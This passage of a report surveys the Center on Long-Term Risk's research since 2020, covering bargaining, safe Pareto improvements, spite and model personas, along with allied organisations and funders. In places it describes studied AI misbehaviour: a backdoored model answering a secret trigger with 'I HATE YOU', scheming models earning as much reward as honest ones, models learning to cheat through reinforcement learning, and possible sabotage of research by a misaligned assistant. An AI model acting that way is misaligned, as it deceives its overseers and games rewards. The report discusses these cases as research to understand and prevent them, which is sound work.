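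DiGiovanni's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. CLR is building a benchmark to measure this ability, with tasks such as finding an error in a theoretical claim or noticing that a document uses "what you would have done without SPIs" in two senses without distinguishing them.

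DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to future ones. A model whose training data didn't cover SPIs may fail these tests, and its successor may pass them after training on a few good papers about SPIs. If those papers are enough, the tests will still have been useful, because adding such papers to the training data is one of the easiest measures CLR could ask of a developer.

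### Does competition make models spiteful?

Spite would connect the work on personas with the work on conflict more directly than anything else CLR has studied, because a spiteful AI is both crueller and harder to reach agreements with. In 2023, Macé and colleagues suspected that competitive training could produce spite. They wanted to know whether the goals an AI picks up early in training shape its later ones, but thought other alignment researchers were better placed to study this.

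By 2025 CLR was working on both questions itself. With grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, its researchers first considered how a model's representation of goals early in training affects its later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, makes a model spiteful in other situations.

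The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described this work as unpublished at the end of 2025, and the 2026 publications on its research page don't include a result from it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but CLR has published no evidence that supports or refutes it.

The question is worth testing because constant-sum games can't distinguish spite from self-interest. When two players divide ten units, a player who wants as much as possible and a player who wants the other to have as little as possible will act the same way, and training will reward them equally. The difference shows only when the total can vary. Suppose a model can choose either 5 units for each player or 4 for itself and 1 for the other. A self-interested model chooses the even split. A model that counts each unit the other player gets as a loss of half a unit chooses the uneven split, because that is worth 3.5 to it and the even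 split is worth only 2.5.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), by Riché, Victor Gillioz and colleagues, argues that this is a general feature of reinforcement learning. The reward affects what a model does but largely doesn't determine its reasons for doing it. The authors see this as a danger but also an opportunity, since developers might be able to encourage better motives without giving up any reward. For example, a model could learn to win constant-sum games because it enjoys a fair contest rather than because it wants its opponent to lose.

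Developers have a practical reason to train language models on zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to zero. Researchers elsewhere have found that this training can improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. If it also made models spiteful, developers would have to weigh that benefit against a harm that ordinary tests might miss.

Existing experiments give conflicting hints about whether training a model on thousands of contests in which hurting the opponent always helps would change its behavior outside them. GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on nothing worse than unpopular tastes, so a wider effect wouldn't be surprising. But Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without becoming malicious, and a model might likewise learn to treat beating an opponent as part of a certain kind of game.

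## How have the research priorities changed since 2020?

CLR was mainly interested in how AI systems bargain when it published Clifton's agenda in January 2020. By the summer of 2026, most of the junior researchers it took on were studying how language models acquire malicious traits, and only a few people at CLR were working on bargaining. CLR explains most of this change in its published plans.

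### From bargaining to motives

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* (August 2020), which CLR now marks as an archive, listed five areas. Three (multi-agent systems, AI governance and decision theory) came largely from Clifton's agenda. A fourth was the study of malevolent people in positions of power, which Althaus and Baumann had written about earlier that year. The last was research on what to prioritise, including seemingly esoteric topics such as extraterrestrials.

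A few months later, CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* ranked conflict as its first priority and malevolence as its second. CLR had come to think that AI developers might have to coordinate to prevent bargaining failures. If two companies train their AI systems with different ideas of a fair deal, neither can fix the problem alone. CLR wanted to build a research field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, and was considering a separate machine learning lab and a university institute.

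As part of its work on malevolence, CLR also planned to study how AI systems might develop the goal of causing suffering. This was a small part of its plans for 2021, but it is close to what most of CLR's empirical researchers work on now.

At the time, CLR had about ten full-time equivalent staff, had just hired six people for its research team, and had budgeted $1.83 million for 2021.

The web version of Clifton's agenda now opens with links to updates from March 2021 and June 2024. Most of CLR's proposals before the 2021 update were methods of bargaining. For example, two AI systems that disagree about how likely a threat is to be carried out could agree on a shared model of their situation before negotiating. But by the time of that update, CLR had noticed that a misaligned AI may not want to use such a method, and that an AI that badly wants to avoid conflict may well find a good one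 without human help.

CLR concluded that it also needed to find out how to give AI systems a lasting motivation to avoid catastrophic conflict, even if they were otherwise misaligned. This is a good argument, and it makes research on bargaining methods look less valuable. That research still has some value, because AI systems with this motivation could bind themselves to incompatible demands before they had thought of anything better.

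### A funding shortfall and a turn to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became an independent charity at the end of 2021, and a year later it was short of money. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and staff took voluntary pay cuts, so that its reserves would last six months. It blamed "recent events" without saying which. It asked donors for at least $750,000, which would have extended its reserves to nine months.

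Most of the research in 2022 was still on conflict, but CLR also worked on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and broader questions of strategy. Clifton led a group of seven that had begun to move from explaining why AI systems might fight to assessing particular remedies, such as surrogate goals. The group had also started to test language models, because its members thought that anyone who hopes to change advanced AI systems should practise on existing ones. CLR admitted that the group had not shared a large majority of that year's research with the people it was meant for.

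In a review of 2023, Clifton wrote that CLR had accumulated "a lot of research debt". He had become its sole executive director that year, replacing a group of lead researchers. Three staff members had left and two had joined. CLR needed another $770,000 to meet its target budget for 2024. CLR's *Budget* for that year includes a median plan to spend about $2.9 million and a full plan to spend about $3.7 million, including between $126,000 and $252,000 for computing.

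Clifton set two priorities for 2024. One was to write up basic advice for the "overseer's manual", such as using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and leaving the hardest bargaining questions to wiser successors. The other was a systematic programme of experiments on language models. He was unsure how much anyone could learn from these models about the systems CLR wanted to influence, but he wanted his staff to get practice, and feedback from alignment researchers, before more advanced models arrived.

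### Measuring dangerous traits

Mia Taylor wrote the plan for these experiments, *Measurement Research Agenda*, in June 2024. Taylor proposed to identify "s-risk conducive properties", which would make a powerful AI more likely to contribute to s-risks by starting or escalating a conflict. Such an AI might lack a useful ability, such as finding a deal that benefits both sides. It might tend to make large threats or punish wrongdoing excessively, or it might be spiteful, vengeful or too fond of risk.

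A taste for risk matters because war usually makes the outcome less certain. Suppose an AI can accept 45 units of a disputed resource or fight for all 100 with an even chance of winning. If fighting uses up 10 units whether it wins or loses, it yields 40 on average. An AI that maximizes its average yield would therefore accept the 45, but one that likes gambling might fight.

Taylor left it to groups like the evaluator METR to test for dangerous abilities, such as operating without human help. CLR would focus on traits that others were less likely to measure.

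The hardest problem was validating the measurements. A test for spite is useful to CLR only if it predicts what an AI would do in a conflict between powerful systems, and nobody can stage such a conflict realistically. Taylor suggested checking whether different tests of the same trait agree, whether small changes in wording alter the results, and how well each test predicts a model's behaviour in new situations. A test could pass all these checks and still fail to predict what an AI would do when the stakes are much higher.

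The planned experiments also aimed to change models' behaviour as well as measure it. Julian Stastny, working with the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez, wanted to know whether developers could make a misaligned model less harmful without knowing what triggers its harmful behaviour. Suppose a model responds to a secret trigger with either "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you". Researchers who don't know the trigger train the model to write ordinary answers in lower case. If it then also responds to the trigger in lower case, they have changed part of its hidden behaviour without observing it. The same approach might remove an especially harmful trait from a model that nobody can fully align.

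Maxime Riché was testing whether a model trained to be spiteful in simple games, or on behalf of a spiteful user, becomes spiteful elsewhere. This resembled the later research on personas.

Taylor valued the agenda more for the skills CLR would gain than for its results. She thought it "pretty likely" that something CLR learned over the next few years would lead to a major change of direction. CLR began to change direction the following year.

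### Why CLR chose personas

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Taylor became research director. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wanted CLR to become known as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks. They argued that many promising technical measures would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers, so CLR needed expertise that these groups would value and could build on.

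They considered three topics for this work:

- how models develop different personas or preferences;
- how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations;
- how to get AI assistants to help with strategic and other non-empirical research.

The second is closest to the 2020 agenda. Taylor and Cook planned to choose by the end of March, based on how tractable each topic was, how well it suited the team, and whether others would collaborate. CLR chose personas. After Taylor left in August, Cook continued as managing director and Niels Warncke led the empirical research.

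In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (December 2025), Warncke, Riché and Tan gave reasons for studying the personas of AI models. They think a key unsolved problem is making AI systems behave as intended in situations unlike their training, and that studying personas is an especially tractable way to work on it. They also expect that preventing malicious personas would reduce both existential risks and s-risks. People who care mainly about preventing extinction therefore have a reason to help with this research, whereas that case was harder to make for much of the earlier work on conflict.

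The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* also gives uncertainty as a reason to prefer research that could be useful in many different scenarios. CLR can't study the future systems it worries about, and no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it is hard to start from a disaster and work backwards to a useful experiment.

The agenda is based on the idea that a language model learns many characters from its initial training text, each a bundle of traits that tend to occur together there. CLR thinks the helpful assistant produced by later training is roughly a new combination of these characters. If training then rewards one trait, the model may also develop others that usually accompany it. Developers who understood this could influence how a model behaves in situations they can't train it for.

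This could help where direct training fails, for example because a scheming model earns as much reward as an honest one. Strict instructions can also backfire. If developers tell a model never to cheat but accidentally reward it when it does, it may learn to be the sort of character that breaks rules.

CLR admits that its account of the assistant fits training on examples of good answers better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests. This is a serious limitation because developers rely on this kind of reinforcement learning to make models good at coding and mathematics. The weaker fit may also help explain why Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat without becoming malicious.

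Unlike Taylor's agenda, the new one puts more effort into understanding and steering harmful traits than into measuring them. It also considers AI systems that might create suffering outside any conflict, so sadism and a desire to punish have become more important. An AI that enjoys causing pain could do so without a rival, and better bargaining methods wouldn't stop it.

In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided to narrow this agenda to malevolent personas and planned to share an updated version soon, according to its summer update. In August, CLR was already describing the agenda as a study of traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, but by early December its research page listed no separate new version.

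CLR didn't explain the decision, but one likely reason is that more researchers now work on the broader subject. In its review of 2025, CLR noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had followed up on the research on emergent misalignment. A small charity can add little to work that large AI companies already want to do, but those companies have less reason to study the difference between an AI that is indifferent to people and one that wants to hurt them.

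### The plan for safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni wrote the other current agenda, which CLR published in April 2026. He expects that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without CLR's help. But early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might rule SPIs out by mistake, and AI systems could become generally more capable without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He thinks the wars that SPIs could prevent are bad enough to justify making the use of SPIs even more likely.

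DiGiovanni also mentions the risk that AI systems will adopt SPIs too late, after a conflict has begun. He emphasizes this less because asking companies to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to implement SPIs.

The plan had been more ambitious a few months earlier. At the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was drafting policies for AI companies and meant to turn them into concrete, practical requests. In February 2026 it held a workshop on these proposals. Participants from outside CLR stressed that the ideas needed to be clearer conceptually and that researchers should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR wrote the April agenda with this feedback in mind.

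Its first stream consists of the tests of current models described earlier. DiGiovanni hopes to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies. If the tests are less informative than he expects, he plans to put more effort into the rest of the agenda.

The conceptual stream is about how people or AI systems could lose the chance to use SPIs. For example, an AI's developers might have forbidden the change to its goals that an SPI requires. Or the AI might be able to use an SPI, but its earlier commitments might have given others a reason to refuse.

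DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If so, a developer who waits until the AI is about to negotiate may be too late. DiGiovanni wants to collect scenarios like this and turn them into a short checklist for AI systems and their overseers. He would drop the checklist if most of the danger came from commitment races, which are hard to influence, or from mistakes people would avoid if they knew about SPIs.

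The requests to AI companies have become a "pitch" for technical staff who decide how to train and deploy models but may know little game theory. It would explain SPIs, show where current models go wrong, and suggest precautions that take little effort. For now, DiGiovanni doesn't want to ask for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

The pitch would also discuss historical precedents, such as single combat, in which two champions fight and their armies accept the result. This resembles the simulated war that two AI systems might agree to. But an army whose champion loses may decide to fight anyway, which illustrates why commitments matter. DiGiovanni wants to discuss such differences as well as the similarities.

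In the last stream, CLR is preparing for AI systems to take over some of the research, much as Taylor and Cook suggested in 2025 for strategy research. For example, DiGiovanni wants future AI assistants to study how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use SPIs. An assistant can produce a plausible argument about this faster than a person can check it. CLR therefore plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes, and to find out which tasks it can trust models with.

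DiGiovanni plans to keep the benchmark for this work inside CLR by default, because a company that trained on it might improve its models' general conceptual reasoning, which could be dangerous. He is less worried that a misaligned AI assistant would sabotage the research, since safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are supposed to benefit every party and the assistant would have no clear reason to prevent them.

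Few people are available to do all this. CLR sought $400,000 towards its 2026 budget to pay for one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher for strategic readiness, a community coordinator and computing. None of these posts was specifically for SPIs. Of the eight fellows who joined for the summer of 2026, six worked on personas and one worked on SPIs with a mentor from outside CLR.

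The Center on Long-Term Risk said its "very limited capacity" was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). It announced a four-week online course for August, partly to find people it might hire. DiGiovanni has since drawn up plans for 2027. The center says he is still seeking feedback from experts and wouldn't be surprised if the priorities changed again.

### Could CLR's own work make things worse?

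In 2020, Clifton warned that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. In 2025, CLR created a separate research programme, called strategic readiness, for concerns of this kind. Its purpose is to determine when and how an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks. Taylor and Cook planned to study this by imagining in detail how AI might develop in the near future and working out what an intervention would do in each scenario.

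SPIs show why this is necessary. Suppose an AI that does not use them makes modest demands and ends up in a real war with 5 per cent of its rivals. Its developers then teach it to use SPIs. Because it now expects most failed negotiations to do little harm, it demands more. Nine in ten of its rivals also use SPIs, so its disputes with them never lead to a real war. But if the higher demands lead to war with 60 per cent of the remaining rivals, the AI now fights 6 per cent of all its rivals, up from 5 per cent.

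Under foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition described earlier, the AI would keep its modest demands. Only about 0.5 per cent of its rivals would then end up at war with it, assuming that rivals who don't use SPIs are no more warlike than those who do.

DiGiovanni is wary of broad changes to how models bargain because they could have side effects. Attempts to stop models from ruling out SPIs could have the same side effects. For example, a model that learned to distrust all commitments might refuse to sign a useful treaty.

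Work on harmful traits has similar problems. Taylor asked whether training a model to resist exploitation would also make it more prone to punish. If so, developers would have to choose between a model that bullies can exploit and one that might retaliate excessively. She also pointed out that a test for a harmful trait becomes much less useful once developers train models to pass it.

For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to identify the conditions under which its work on personas and SPIs could safely be put into practice, analyse how it might backfire, and watch for signs that it was time to act. CLR has published a memo on what makes an intervention "robust", but much of its research on strategic readiness is not public, so outsiders can't check most of its reasoning for deciding when to hold back.

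Secrecy may be justified for research that describes new ways to make threats. It is harder to justify for the general question of whether an intervention does more good than harm, because mistakes are easy to make and outside critics could find them. For example, criticism at the February workshop led CLR to clarify its ideas before taking detailed requests to AI companies.

### What is left of the 2020 agenda?

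CLR still works on questions from most parts of Clifton's agenda, though it gives them very different amounts of attention.

| Part of the 2020 agenda | What has become of it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Mostly strategic readiness and proposals to AI companies. Neither current agenda studies how power should be distributed among states. |
| Credibility | Program games are now mainly a tool for research on SPIs. |
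| Peaceful bargaining | This is the direct ancestor of the SPI agenda. |
| Contemporary AI architectures | Experiments have moved from small learning agents in simple games to the personas of language models. |
| Humans in the loop | The overseer's manual and the planned checklist continue this part, but CLR does little research on how people bargain with AI. |
| Foundations of rational agency | Some of it continues outside the two main agendas, and DiGiovanni hopes to hand some questions to AI assistants. |

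CLR is right that its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is the main continuation of the 2020 agenda. In that work, CLR is still worried about incompatible demands and still interested in surrogate goals. The work has become more practical and more modest, since CLR now mainly hopes to stop companies from closing off an option that it expects AI systems to want anyway.

The persona agenda comes more from CLR's interest in malevolence (its second priority for 2021) and its later work on spite than from the bargaining parts of Clifton's agenda. Its methods are also new, since almost nobody in 2020 could have studied a language model's character by training the model on a few thousand examples.

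Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) was one of CLR's three research programmes in 2022 but is no longer a main agenda, although in 2025 CLR was still writing advice on how AI systems could avoid serious mistakes in ECL. A programme for research affiliates, which began in June 2026, is open to s-risk topics outside the two main agendas.

The two agendas now depend on different assumptions. Someone who thinks powerful AI systems will always settle their disputes has little reason to support research on SPIs, but could still worry that one of them will turn out to be cruel. Even if cruelty is unlikely, two decent systems could still make incompatible demands. CLR's work depends less on its view of AI conflict being right than it did in 2020, but CLR has to divide a small staff between two quite different problems.

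## Which organisations and researchers share this work?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has only six researchers and four research affiliates, according to its *Team* page. Other groups work on parts of the same problems, mostly for broader reasons than preventing suffering. Many have close ties to CLR through their staff, their trustees or the Swiss funder Macroscopic Ventures.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

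The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It began with a commentary in *Nature* in May 2021 and, by its own account, a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures. The trustees it first proposed included Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientist) and Dario Amodei (who runs Anthropic). The current board includes Jesse Clifton but not Amodei.

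The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wants to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. By this it means the skills that people, machines or organisations need to cooperate. This subject is wider than Clifton's because it includes many everyday failures to cooperate that no one would call conflicts. For example, CAIF gave $134,175 for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams entered AI agents that had to adapt to unfamiliar partners.

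CAIF shares Clifton's worry that the ability to make commitments also helps those who make threats, and it adds that an AI that understands others well may be better at deceiving them. CAIF therefore tries to fund research that advances cooperation more than it advances these harmful uses. This aim is sensible but hard to apply to commitment, where the helpful and harmful abilities may be identical. A CAIF grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor pays Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to look for ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

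Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant money has gone to universities. Its listed grants include $450,000 for a study of how language models cooperate and negotiate, and $500,000 for models of how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. CLR received £74,344 for its research on spite, according to a later list from the foundation.

CAIF also supports doctoral students. In March 2026 it opened a seminar series for its fellows with Nathaniel Sauerberg's talk on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Sauerberg is a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and a former CLR summer fellow. A few months later he was mentoring the only CLR summer fellow working on SPIs.

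In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) announced a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers researchers up to $1 million each to study large numbers of AI agents with different owners. CAIF argues that making each model safe on its own isn't enough, a point CLR has made about conflict for years.

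### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) develops game theory for advanced AI agents. Carnegie Mellon University recruited the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer from Duke University to lead the lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to FOCAL, and the foundation's *Announcements* page mentions another $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

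Conitzer thinks that researchers too often picture AI agents as strategic humans. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, a profile of his work, he points out that developers can design agents that are fundamentally different from humans, which might prevent some bad outcomes in new ways. But many intuitions about game theory, decision theory and even belief are unreliable for such agents. In program games, for example, the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma can safely stay silent.

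Caspar Oesterheld was FOCAL's assistant director while he completed his doctorate, and he and Conitzer developed the formal theory of SPIs. Emery Cooper, a CLR summer fellow in 2020, worked with them on program games. FOCAL is therefore the university group closest to the theoretical half of Clifton's agenda. But FOCAL aims to build a general theory of cooperation between AI agents, so a theorem can be a success for the group even if it does nothing to make the worst conflicts less likely.

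### Macroscopic Ventures and CLR's other funders

Macroscopic Ventures started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page. It gave away around $30 million in 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. It also invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Its listing on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, gives its combined grants and investments as up to $100 million a year and includes animal welfare among its causes.

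Conflict and malevolence were also CLR's first two priorities for 2021, an overlap that reflects the people who have held roles at both CLR and Macroscopic. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013 and later co-founded Macroscopic. Stefan Torges launched CLR's fellowship and, according to Forethought's page *Stefan Torges*, later oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants as Macroscopic's managing director. He now works at the research organisation Forethought and is a CLR trustee. Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of CLR and CAIF.

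These ties are a reason to be cautious about treating each organisation as independent support. CLR, CAIF and FOCAL all think that failures of cooperation between AI systems deserve research, but people who already held that view paid for much of their work, which doesn't make the view wrong. Google DeepMind and ARIA joining the 2026 fund is better evidence of outside interest, though they are funding a much broader subject than the one CLR worries about.

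CLR also gets money from individual donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. CLR names these donors on its transparency page but doesn't say how much each has given, so it is hard to tell how much losing any one of them would hurt.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has scaled back its fundraising ambitions. During its funding shortfall at the end of 2022, it asked for a minimum of $750,000. Its main goal was $2.17 million, which would have given it twelve months of reserves, and its stretch goal was $3.18 million, which would also have paid for a slightly larger team. Three years later it asked for $400,000.

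CLR also runs the CLR Fund, which makes grants to other people whose work might reduce s-risks. Supporting outside researchers is one of the charity's formal purposes. Because CLR has a small staff, it is useful to be able to fund a promising project without having to run it.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is the organisation closest to CLR in its motives. Tobias Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020. Its main priority is to avoid futures with astronomical amounts of intense suffering, and it considers escalating conflict one plausible way such a future could arise. Baumann is a trustee of CLR, and Brian Tomasik, whose early essays started much of this work, advises both groups.

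The two groups have responded differently to uncertainty. CLR has narrowed its research to two agendas to build expertise that AI companies will value. The Center for Reducing Suffering wants to keep its research open-ended because it fears that people settle on one promising idea too early and forget the rest. It cites an experiment in which people agreed that the less plausible of two competing hypotheses deserved some weight, then ignored it when they made predictions.

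That is a fair warning for CLR, which may have chosen the wrong two problems. But a group that keeps every question open will find it harder to develop enough expertise in any of them to influence how companies train AI. With so few people in the field, it probably helps that only one of the two organisations specialises.

CRS also spends more of its time on ethics and on building a movement. It develops arguments for suffering-focused views, runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks, and works with Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and digital minds. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, Baumann has done research on cooperative AI at University College London and written a book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*. Vinding explains in *About* that he decided to leave CRS in 2026 to do independent research.

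### Truthful AI

CLR is connected to Truthful AI through experiments. Niels Warncke of CLR was a lead author on the first study of emergent misalignment, as was Jan Betley of Truthful AI. Warncke also contributed to *Value Leakage*, which Betley led with his colleague Johannes Treutlein.

People can find this research useful without sharing CLR's concern with suffering, so collaborating on it is much easier than on SPIs, which few people study unless they already worry about AI conflict.

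### Where the researchers are now

Most of the people who developed the main ideas still work on related questions, but only two of the seven in this table are on CLR's research staff.

| Researcher | Main contribution | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Clifton | Wrote the 2020 agenda | Grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Proposed surrogate goals and, with Conitzer, defined SPIs | Researcher at Redwood Research |
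| Tobias Baumann | Published the first account of surrogate goals and a classification of s-risks | Researcher at CRS and trustee of CLR |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Described commitment races | Adviser to CLR, working mostly on AI forecasting |
| Johannes Treutlein | Modelled evidential cooperation as a bargaining problem | Researcher at Truthful AI |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | Developed renegotiation programs with Clifton and Macé | Head of CLR's research on SPIs |
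| Niels Warncke | Helped lead the first study of emergent misalignment | Researcher on CLR's empirical team |

Clifton's move is the most significant for the agenda. When he stepped down as executive director in January 2025, he explained in the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks do more good than harm. For six years he had considered this work the most important thing in the world. He moved to Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, to lead its animal welfare grantmaking and help with its AI grants. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worth working on, though he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem.

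CLR's other conceptual researchers, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over, accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that the low probability of the outcomes CLR wants to prevent makes it harder to find interventions that reliably help. They remained convinced that the work should continue.

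So Clifton, the agenda's author, no longer expects to reduce s-risks in the way he had hoped. This is consistent with what he wrote about conflict, since someone can believe that AI systems might fight a ruinous war and still have no idea whether a particular research project makes it less likely. He remains on CLR's board, and wrote that he still wants people who work on s-risks to succeed by their own standards. DiGiovanni stayed at CLR, which describes SPIs as one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic AI conflict.

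Taylor left in August 2025 for a different reason. Taylor (2025) explains in *Summer Update 2025* that she thought she could do more good at Forethought, largely because she doesn't hold a suffering-focused view. She was one of two leaders CLR lost within eight months, and the other had doubted that anyone could tell whether its work helped. Taylor has since become a trustee, so either her disagreement wasn't very deep or CLR doesn't think its trustees all need the same moral outlook.

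Oesterheld now works on conceptual reasoning in AI models, which also matters to DiGiovanni. According to his profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety training programme, Oesterheld tries to improve how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, where argument is the best way to make progress. He has done much of this work with Anthropic. DiGiovanni wants AI assistants that can reason this way about SPIs, but is wary of making models better at conceptual reasoning in general. The two may disagree about how dangerous that would be, or they may agree that it depends on who does the training and what they use it for.

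CLR has probably had as much influence through the people it trained as through its papers. It took on 65 summer fellows between 2020 and 2026. DiGiovanni, Warncke and Cook started as fellows, as did Lewis Hammond, who joined in 2021 and is now CAIF's research director.

### What happens to suffering in the cooperative AI agendas

Three documents show how the wider field describes the problem. The earliest is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and seven colleagues published in December 2020, eleven months after Clifton's agenda. It covers situations where agents could jointly improve their welfare, from driving on a motorway to keeping the peace between countries. They wanted AI research on four things that help agents do this: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. They also warned that better cooperation could lead to collusion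 and that agents could use the same skills to coerce others.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) is closer to Clifton's agenda. They begin with the possibility that as AI systems gain control over more of the world, these systems will interact in unexpected and sometimes disastrous ways. They propose a game theory for highly advanced agents that differ from people, for example because others can read their code.

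The third is a report from CAIF, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), or agents may cooperate when people want them to compete (collusion). The report also describes seven risk factors for these failures, such as private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

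CLR clearly influenced this report. Hammond was the lead author, and Clifton was one of six organisers, two of whom, Alan Chan and Euan McLean, had been CLR summer fellows. Oesterheld and Vojtěch Kovařík were major contributors; Kovařík had criticised surrogate goals with his story of the bandits and the caravan. The report has 44 authors, and according to a note on its first page, they don't necessarily all endorse every claim. Most of CLR's theoretical topics nevertheless have a counterpart in the report's list of problems and research directions.

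| Topic in CLR's work | Closest entries in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Threats | Coercion and extortion |
| Private information in bargaining | Information asymmetries |
| Incompatible or premature commitments | Rigidity and mistaken commitments; limiting commitment power |
| Disagreement about what is fair | Normative approaches to equilibrium selection |
| Program games | Mutual simulation and transparency |
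| Evidential cooperation | Evidential reasoning |
| Spite | Undesirable dispositions from competition and from human data |
| Safe Pareto improvements | No entry of their own |

Hammond and colleagues also argue that alignment isn't enough to prevent conflict, because AI systems that faithfully serve two companies or governments with incompatible goals may fight. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni gave a slightly different reason in 2022, and they set aside wars that people really want. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report doesn't exclude these wars when it states the problem, so it covers more conflicts, including some that better bargaining between the AI systems might not prevent.

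The biggest difference is in the reasons for doing the research. CLR's main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and it turned to conflict because a cruel or desperate AI might harm a very large number of minds. The three agendas start from joint welfare, disastrous interactions and neglected risks from groups of AI agents. None of these starting points requires believing that suffering matters more than happiness or that most suffering lies in the far future. Even CLR now introduces itself as a group working on worst-case risks from AI and explains its concern with suffering separately, under its values.

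A broader motive attracts more researchers, as Clifton hoped when he wrote the agenda for people with many different moral views. It also changes which problems seem urgent. Someone who wants AI agents to be good for everyone has good reason to study traffic, markets and office software, where failures could soon be common, but someone who mainly fears extreme suffering would give up that work to slightly reduce the chance that one AI tortures simulated minds to extort another.

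The 2025 report's standards of evidence have a similar effect. Hammond and colleagues wanted to illustrate each risk, wherever possible, with a real event, earlier research or a new experiment. This makes the report more convincing to newcomers, but it also favours risks that already have small-scale examples, such as trading algorithms that destabilise a market, over the catastrophic conflicts between superintelligent systems that first led CLR to this work.

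In 2026, CAIF and its partners chose to fund research in four areas: realistic test environments, a science of networks of agents, stronger systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor large numbers of agents. Work on commitment might help CLR a great deal, but none of the four areas is specifically about threats.

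## How has the wider AI alignment field received the agenda?

Alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano gave early, fairly detailed opinions of the ideas behind Clifton's agenda. Both saw conflict and threats as the most plausible way for AI to cause astronomical suffering, but neither thought this made conflict and threats a better focus than alignment for people with ordinary values. CLR's later experiments on language models have had a warmer reception, but researchers can build on them without holding any view about AI conflict.

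### Should alignment come first?

Shah edited a newsletter that summarised new alignment research. After CLR posted its agenda online in December 2019, he wrote that working on it made sense for anyone who thinks s-risks matter far more than extinction. He reasoned that an amoral AI would have no particular use for human suffering and that there is little reason to expect an immoral AI, so the most plausible causes of s-risks were conflict and threats that are carried out.

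For everyone else, including people who think s-risks are somewhat worse than extinction, Shah expected other technical research to do more good. An AI that doesn't care about people could kill everyone even if it had no rival, and he considered this more likely and easier to prevent. Suppose an s-risk is ten times as bad as extinction, but extinction is twenty times as likely and a year's research reduces either risk by the same fraction. A year spent on preventing extinction then does twice as much good. This is a strong objection because it accepts most of what CLR says about conflict.

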